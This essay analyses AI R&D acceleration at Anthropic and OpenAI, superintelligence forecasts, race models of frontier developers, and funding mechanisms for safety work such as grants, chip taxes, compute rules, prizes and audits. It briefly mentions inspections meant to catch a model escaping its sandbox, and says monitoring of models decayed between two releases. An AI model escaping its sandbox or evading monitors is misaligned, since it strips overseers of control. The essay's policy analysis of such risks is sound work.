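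Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent success rate doesn't measure reliability. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty in its tasks. These are good reasons not to take the hours literally. They count less against the trend, since METR gave older models much the same test. But developers train models most effectively on work that a computer can check, so scores on checkable tasks may be rising faster than ability at everything else.

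A test closer to real jobs gives much lower scores. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, which gives agents long tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 percent of the tasks, and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some of the scores. GDPx is too new to show how quickly the 12 percent is rising.

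The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. The agreement with METR's trend supports this estimate, though both measures rely on tasks that are easy to score.

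### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic may now be improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data for the assessment. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its public evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that unreleased models account for much of the acceleration.

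Other analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Part of Anthropic's gain may therefore have come from catching up with its rivals. Toby Ord also gets 1.4 by treating Mythos as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores are only the public part of METR's evidence and weren't the main reason for its conclusion.

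METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that finds spending and other inputs explain much of it. Both can be right, because the money also pays for staff, data and experiments.

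Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. The safety concern is legitimate, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which is about to sell shares.

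Staff estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company for relying on a similar survey. Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, it could be consistent with METR's estimate. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

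AI's share of the work is a poor guide to how fast research is moving. Claude writes more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). In August, it did about a quarter of the company's research from end to end under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. The remaining three-quarters could still limit the speed of research, particularly if it includes choosing what to study.

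Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is two years of progress in one. In August the company said it was below that threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing for its share sale that it had passed the threshold, and that it is still evaluating the implications.

### What OpenAI's records show

Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

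Those four percentages allow a rough estimate of the agents' time horizon, if success falls along the usual S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon would have grown from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon would have grown only from about 13 minutes to 16. The second estimate is less certain because it covers tasks much shorter than those in the data, but it agrees with Naam's. He puts the 80 percent horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and finds that OpenAI's has grown far more slowly than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

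Agents are getting better at long tasks without getting much more dependable on short ones. Their unreliability matters less if a researcher can run ten agents and keep the best result, and more if nobody has time to check the results. The figures may also understate progress because staff may give models harder work as they improve, a problem OpenAI acknowledges.

According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. OpenAI's score on its internal version of Epoch's index has risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This is only 17 percent faster than Epoch's figure of 14, though the two figures cover different periods. Anthropic may have doubled its pace, but OpenAI, its closest rival, doesn't seem to have done so yet.

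METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times and it isn't confident. The evidence fits both a speedup in AI research of a few tens of percent and a pace that has already doubled and will double again. Which is right depends mostly on judgement and reliability, which the tests measure worst.

### Forecasts of different things

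Few forecasters give a date for superintelligence. One exception is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project whose darker ending has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Rodriguez points out that the scenario doesn't reach a speed-up like the one METR found until early 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts, and a scenario describes one path in detail without claiming that its dates are the most likely ones.

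Several people moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt now calls METR's report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance within a year at about one in three. thezvi also quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that the company's research will be nearly fully automated by the end of 2027.

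Larger groups forecast easier milestones and mostly give later dates. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, had two questions about such milestones in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts that spring and also asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The superforecasters' median date was 2047, and the experts' was 2050.

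| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | Superintelligence | One chance in three within a year |
| *AI 2027*, darker ending | Superintelligence | End of 2027 |
| Todd | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027, as a plausible date |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

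Different definitions explain part of the spread. The later Metaculus question requires a system that can assemble a model car, among other things, and an AI system could transform AI research without being able to do that. The institute's milestone covers every desk job, including jobs that nobody has tried to train a model to do. But definitions can't explain the whole gap, which is more than twenty years. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and its survey came before METR's report.

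### A worked illustration

Simple arithmetic can show how money and time change the odds, even though nobody knows the true dates. Suppose mature safeguards and superintelligence each arrive at random, after average waits of $S$ and $C$ years. The waits are exponential, which means that the chance of arrival in the next month is the same however long people have already waited. The chance that safeguards come first is then

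$$\frac{1/S}{1/S + 1/C} = \frac{C}{S + C}.$$

If safeguards take an average of eight years and superintelligence an average of four (both figures are invented), the chance that safeguards come first is 4/(8 + 4), or one in three. Doubling the pace of safety work cuts the average wait for safeguards to four years and raises the chance to one half. Delaying superintelligence to an average of six years instead raises it to 6/(8 + 6), or three in seven. Doing both raises it to 6/(4 + 6), or three in five.

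If AI systems doubled the pace of both safety and capability research, the average wait would fall to four years for safeguards and two for superintelligence, but the chance that safeguards come first would still be one in three. In this illustration, automation improves that chance only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research.

Some safety work can't go faster at any price, such as watching how a model behaves over months of real use. Suppose safeguards need $F$ years of such work on top of the random wait. Superintelligence must then stay away during those years too, which has probability $e^{-F/C}$, so the chance becomes

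$$e^{-F/C} \times \frac{C}{S + C}.$$

The last column of the table adds two years of fixed work.

| Case | No fixed work | Two fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33% | 20% |
| Safety work twice as fast | 50% | 30% |
| Six-year wait for superintelligence | 43% | 31% |
| Both of these changes | 60% | 43% |
| Everything else on both sides twice as fast | 33% | 12% |

Equal acceleration now lowers the chance that safeguards will be ready in time from 20 to 12 percent, because superintelligence arrives sooner while the fixed work takes just as long. Slowing capability also becomes slightly more useful than doubling the pace of safety work, because it gives the fixed work more time too. Part of the fall in the last column comes from making the safety task two years longer. If the fixed years are counted within the original eight-year average instead, the chance is 24 percent before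 any speedup and 15 percent when everything else doubles in speed.

The forecasts above can replace the invented four years. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year implies an average wait of about 2.5 years, and without fixed work the chance of safeguards coming first is then 24 percent. A median date of 2050 implies an average wait of about 34 years, and the chance rises to 81 percent, even if superintelligence arrives as soon as the institute's milestone is reached. Switching from one forecast to the other therefore changes the odds much more than doubling the pace of safety work would.

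A funder doesn't need to settle that disagreement before spending money. If all safety work can be sped up, doubling its pace raises the chance that safeguards will be ready in time by 15 to 17 percentage points, for any average wait for superintelligence between 2.5 and 13 years. If two years of the work can't be sped up, the gain shrinks to about 7 points when the average wait is 2.5 years. People who expect superintelligence very soon and think much of the work can't be hurried therefore have the most reason to prefer slowing AI development.

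### What the illustration leaves out

Exponential waiting times overstate the chance that the slower side finishes first. They give mature safeguards a 12 percent chance of arriving in the first year, which seems high when no family of safeguards has passed all three stages. If each side instead had to complete four random stages in order, with the same average totals of eight years for safeguards and four for superintelligence, safeguards would come first only 17 percent of the time. Doubling the pace of safety work would still raise that chance to one half, an increase twice as large as in the simpler version.

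The arithmetic also treats safeguards as either finished or worthless. If incomplete safeguards would prevent disaster half the time, the chance of avoiding disaster at the starting point would be two in three instead of one in three, and funding could help even if it left the safeguards incomplete. Safeguards can also decay, as monitoring did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but the formula assumes that finished safeguards stay finished.

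The dates when safeguards and superintelligence arrive may also move together. If researchers can do the decisive safety work only on nearly superintelligent systems, safeguards are unlikely to be ready long before superintelligence arrives. Slowing capability progress earlier would then delay the safeguards too, and would give researchers little extra time for that work unless developers slowed down again once they had such systems.

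Developers may use better safeguards as a reason to go faster. Suppose doubling the pace of safety work made them confident enough to shorten the wait for superintelligence from four years to three. The chance that safeguards would be ready in time would then be 43 percent, rather than the 50 percent it would be with a four-year wait. If they shortened the wait to two years, the chance would fall back to one in three, the same as without the extra safety funding.

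### Measurements that would narrow the range

Success rates on real research tasks, sorted by length, would be most useful if every frontier developer published them in the same form. Developers should report the task lengths at which agents succeed 50, 80 and 95 percent of the time, and use a fixed mix of tasks so that a shift to harder assignments doesn't hide progress. Separate figures for safety and capability research would show whether agents are helping one more than the other. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, but that figure measures effort, not how soon safeguards will be ready.

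Comparing the costs of AI and human research could show whether agents can replace researchers on harder problems. METR's "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the AI system achieves more. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1 percent gain. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A rise in the horizon to $100,000 within a year would be strong evidence that AI was taking over substantial research, while a horizon that stayed at a few thousand dollars would suggest that AI was still mostly an assistant.

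Outside evaluators also need regular access to unreleased models. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its test, while its study of Anthropic's internal data lasted 11 weeks. Repeating the longer study every few months at several companies would show whether the doubling lasts and whether it is spreading. If governments could read the redacted parts, they would rely less on trusting METR or the company.

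On the safety side, the most useful thing to learn is how long the work that can't be hurried takes. Developers could record how many months they need to watch a new safeguard in use before they trust it, and how often they later find that they were wrong to trust it. If this work took six months instead of two years, the starting chance in the illustration would be 29 percent instead of 20 percent, and doubling the speed of everything else would lower it only to 26 percent.

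## Who should pay and how

When a developer pays to find out how long people must watch a new safeguard before trusting it, its rivals benefit as much as it does. Suppose a $100 million project would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and three companies each expect to be worth $500 billion if no catastrophe happens. The project is worth $50 million to each company, so none will pay for it alone, even though it is worth $150 million to the three together and far more to everyone else.

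### What a race adds

The companies could share the cost, but chips and staff used for safety don't help a company get ahead in a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a simple model of such a race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In the model, each company chooses how much safety to adopt, more safety slows it down, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing. A company can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

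*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when more companies share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that drops out still suffers if another causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some company heads warn of disaster while investing billions, and why they ask for rules that would also bind their rivals.

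Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two incentives. He asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a racing company accepts it. With $N$ companies, the answer is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi = 0.75\% + 7.5\% = 8.25\%.$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent. It is multiplied by three because each of the three companies considers only a third of the danger its speed adds. The second term is the incentive to race, which depends on $\kappa$, how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and $\pi$, the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. A rule that slowed all three companies together would give none of them a lead and would account for all the danger, so a month's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the danger by just 0.25 percent. A racing company would need a cut 33 times as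 large, but Gan didn't measure that ratio. It depends on $\kappa$, which he chose so that racing companies would put half their compute into capability research.

The table shows how several policies would work in his scenario, which assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if three companies race.

| Policy | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
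| One company almost stops capability research | 35% at its two rivals | 57% |
| Every company gives 10% of compute to safety | 59% | 67.5% |
| Every company gives 25% of compute to safety | 75% | 54% |
| Safety research becomes a quarter more productive | 61% | 66% |
| Common limit on capability research, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common limit, no maximum delay | 0.06% | 6% |

Every policy that leaves capability research unrestricted loses some of its effect, because companies respond to lower danger by racing faster. The table probably exaggerates this loss, because the companies in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the race. When safety takes 25 percent of their compute, capability research takes the other 75 percent. Real companies need revenue, so they would have to keep some compute for customers. Even so, a rule on safety spending alone would leave the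 incentive to race in place.

Fewer companies would also weaken that incentive. With two companies instead of three, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model is 53 percent. But mergers would leave fewer companies in control of a dangerous technology. Fudenberg and Koh also note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the profits of leading companies. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors see some promise in a public AI project that puts safety before speed, which could encourage private developers to be more careful.

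### Grants, a chip tax and cheap compute

Public grants use taxpayers' money to fund research that no developer has enough reason to pay for, and they don't require any company's consent. However, they don't slow the race between companies. If grants made safety research a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the companies' original pace. Once the companies sped up, the chance would be 66 percent, so most of the benefit would remain.

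A tax on AI chips would make the industry pay instead. The four largest buyers plan to invest $725 billion in 2026. If half of that goes on chips, a 1 percent tax would raise about $3.6 billion, nearly twice what the thirteen funders plan to give. The tax would also fall on hospitals, universities and safety researchers unless the law exempted them, and buyers might move data centres abroad.

Making chips more expensive could increase or reduce the danger. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that divide the compute they buy between performance $p$ and safety $s$, where $s$ is the odds of avoiding disaster:

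$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}.$$

$X_p$ and $X_s$ are the compute used for performance and safety, $A$ and $B$ set how productive that compute is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly its returns diminish. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. If identical companies face a higher chip price, safety improves only when $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$.

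Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, and a company with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster halves its compute for both safety and performance. If $\theta$ is 1.5, the chance rises to about 83 percent, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If $\theta$ is 0.5, it falls to about 77 percent, because the lost safety research matters more. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so nobody can say with confidence which case applies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which extra resources for each company always bring AGI closer but raise or lower the danger depending on how many companies are racing. The revenue from a chip tax is therefore a better argument for it than any direct effect on safety.

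A government could instead make compute cheaper for a developer it considers careful. Jensen and colleagues find that a big enough subsidy to one company can make disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because the company gets so far ahead that rivals can hardly compete, and it can then concentrate on safety. But a subsidy that large amounts to choosing the winner, and smaller ones may do harm. A smaller subsidy usually helps if the company receiving it is much more worried than its rivals about how hard safety is. If the company is only somewhat more worried, the subsidy often makes disaster more likely by intensifying the race.

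Restricting the subsidy to safety work would not fully prevent it from funding capability work. A company that already spends $900 million a year on safety compute could accept a $100 million subsidy, cut its own safety spending by the same amount, and spend the savings on capability. The risk is lower if the subsidised compute goes to outside researchers, who are not developing a frontier model, or if the subsidy pays only for safety work beyond what the company was already doing.

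### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

Laws could require each developer to devote a minimum share of its budget or compute to safety, as in the proposal that a third of research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Such a rule would make developers pay and would treat competitors equally. However, developers could relabel other work as safety to comply, and the rule doesn't specify what they should cut to meet it.

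Gan takes up that problem in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. He starts from his usual split of compute, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. In his model, a regulator wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe without delaying any capability by more than 12 months. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months of rapid progress.

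The value of those services rises with the square root of the compute behind them. Cutting the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent therefore costs them

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{35.2}{45}} \approx 11.5\%.$$

The freed compute raises safety's share to 14.8 percent. Taking the same compute from capability research would reduce the danger by 25 percent more, because the slower pace gives safety research more time. But customers would wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research gives up when it finishes.

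Which source is cheaper depends mostly on whether customers can use that released compute. If they can use all of it, their share jumps from 35.2 to 95 percent at the finish, and the value of their services rises by

$$\sqrt{\frac{95}{35.2}} - 1 \approx 64\%.$$

If the released chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customers' share returns only to 45 percent, and the rise is 13 percent. Above the break-even point of 34 percent, delay hurts customers so much that they do better by giving up compute now, while below it capability research should give up some as well.

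Capability research should also contribute if the regulator needs a larger sacrifice. Once customers have lost about 30 percent of their services, the rest is so valuable to them that slowing research sacrifices less than cutting services further for the same gain in safety, even if customers could use all the released compute. The same is true if capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute to begin with. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that capability research should contribute there. However, the 73 percent includes free users and staff use, so the true research share might be below 64 percent. The answer also depends on Gan's assumption about how quickly extra services lose value to customers.

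In the main case, when safety receives compute matters more than where the compute comes from. If safety gets a constant 14.8 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. It falls to 51 percent if safety starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less early on because the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

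The same approach lowers a 25 percent chance of catastrophe to 14 percent. The starting chances of 75 and 25 percent are scenario inputs, so neither they nor the reduced chances of 51 and 14 percent are estimates of real risk. Like Gan's model of pauses, this one relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements. It also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts. In one test, Gan let the danger continue past that point, and a fixed rule with the same limit on lost services left the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent.

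The comparison between customers and capability research is more useful than those percentages, and so is Gan's finding that a regulator should try to learn whether safety work also advances capability. In Gan's tests, not knowing this could make the chosen rule nearly six percentage points worse than the best one. Knowing whether safety research is unproductive didn't reduce that worst case. Funders could therefore help regulators by paying for studies of these spillovers from safety to capability.

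This model has one developer, which does what the regulator asks. In a race, companies required to move compute from customers to safety might also move more of it to capability, as in the table. A rule based on Gan's results would need to set all three shares of compute, and inspectors would need to tell safety work from capability work.

### Prizes for things judges can recognise

A prize costs its sponsor little unless somebody succeeds, and the sponsor doesn't have to guess who will. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a $5–20 million prize for independently supervised inspections between frontier developers. Manifund reports that the inspections should look for risks such as leaks from a company or a model escaping its sandbox before release. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other donors, up to another $5 million. The prize has no deadline,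 and the fund will consider grants to help with the inspections.

The sum is too small to change a frontier developer's finances, but it could pay for lawyers and inspectors, and it gives companies that already want inspections an opportunity to agree on them. Judges can also tell whether an inspection took place, though not as easily whether it was thorough.

Alignment is much harder to reward this way. The forum post *AI safety prizes* doubts that anyone can describe a solution in technical detail. It considers a prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, awarded once a varied panel of researchers agreed that alignment was solved. But progress is more likely to come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would reward poorly. Annual prizes for the best papers would reward smaller steps, but they would take up experts' time and depend on their opinions. The post suggests limiting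 such prizes to work outside the frontier companies.

Prizes have worked on a small scale for tests of AI systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes its SafeBench competition, which attracted nearly 100 entries and gave $250,000 to eight of them. Three won $50,000 each, including Cybench, which measures models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Judges could assess how clear each test was and how easily others could score it. But more than 90 percent of the entrants won nothing. People without a salary or savings can't easily work on those terms, so prizes are a poor replacement for grants to newcomers.

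### Audits that developers pay for

If a law requires a company to hire auditors before it releases a frontier model, the company's customers and shareholders pay for the audit, rather than taxpayers. Regular demand for audits would also give outside groups a reason to develop better tests. But a fixed fee takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. A $5 million audit would cost less than Anthropic spends on compute in three hours, but it would use a tenth of the annual budget of a start-up that spends $50 million. It therefore makes sense to apply the requirement only to the most capable models.

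The White House accord of September 2026 includes outside audits but isn't a law. The six companies say they are "committed to doing this" and acknowledge that legislation may make sense later. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. According to Gan, it also doesn't change the incentive to race, because a company that passes every audit still gains as much from speeding up. His model doesn't cover how well the audits work, so it leaves out how an auditor could reduce the danger by finding a serious flaw and persuading a company to delay a release.

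Making the accord's audits compulsory would stop companies from dropping them when they become inconvenient, but it wouldn't limit the pace of research. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Companies that agreed to slow down together would be restricting competition, so they might want the government's explicit permission first.

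A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. State measures such as SB 315 in Illinois and California's auditor registry should therefore be judged partly on who selects the auditor and who can see the results. A registry can help exclude unqualified auditors, but it does little about leniency if companies can choose freely from the list. A regulator could instead collect the fees and assign the auditors. Developers would still pay, but they could no longer reward a favourable report.

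### When the funder has a stake in the answer

Company funding does less harm when it is used to build a safeguard than to evaluate one. If OpenAI funds a new monitor, other researchers can test it by trying to get past it. But readers of an OpenAI-funded assessment of whether a model is safe enough to release have to trust the author's judgement.

The grantees of the AI industry's shared research fund include Apollo Research, which also tests the companies' models. The companies' own forum took over management of the fund from an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Apollo still questioned how much its own tests of GPT-6 Astra showed, so the funding hasn't made it uncritical. Its independence would be easier to trust if an outside committee had the final say over grants.

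The Alignment Project separates donors from decisions more clearly. OpenAI's $7.5 million went to projects that experts had already reviewed, so the company had little chance to steer the selection. That protection is weaker in later rounds, when the British institute that runs the fund may hope for another gift and hesitate to support work that embarrasses the donor. The institute also tests OpenAI's models, though the gift pays for outside projects, not for that testing. Multi-year gifts that companies can't withdraw would reduce the pressure to please donors.

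Researchers who avoid company money often depend on Coefficient Giving instead. Coefficient also invests in for-profit AI companies, which could give it a financial reason to favour policies that raise their value. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient said it and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, would by default donate such shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The charity says Coefficient plans to invest several hundred million dollars in such companies by the end of 2027. Higher share prices would still help a cause Coefficient supports, but this is a much weaker interest than owning the shares.

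Giving away shares doesn't make grantees less dependent on Coefficient. A group that gets most of its money from one foundation has reason to avoid criticising it, and may choose projects it expects the foundation's staff to like. If the foundation misjudges which research matters, much of the field can make the same mistake. Other donors can also use their money to influence what people say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of a researcher's public statements, which it called objectionable and contrary to its values. Donors are entitled to do this, but researchers can speak more freely when they have several possible funders.

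Some funders have tried to spread decision-making power among more people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each to approve faster grants. Astralis has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments or political parties active in AI policy. This rule protects it from several conflicts of interest but excludes the Anthropic and OpenAI staff who may become some of the field's largest donors. The field probably needs a few funders with rules this strict, especially for evaluating companies, but could be less strict about who funds tools.

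Governments also have conflicts of interest. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a department that also helps the country's AI industry grow, and its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. A critical report can embarrass a company whose investment the government wants. Politicians can also stop an official tester from publishing its assessments, as the American administration did with CAISI.

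Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says political support for the British institute has weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle what took years to build. Founders Pledge was arguing for its own grants, and the extra £120 million in the October Budget suggests that the institute still has support in the Treasury. But ministers could remove that money in a later Budget. A law that guaranteed the institute several years of funding and the right to publish its findings would protect it more than a larger budget alone.
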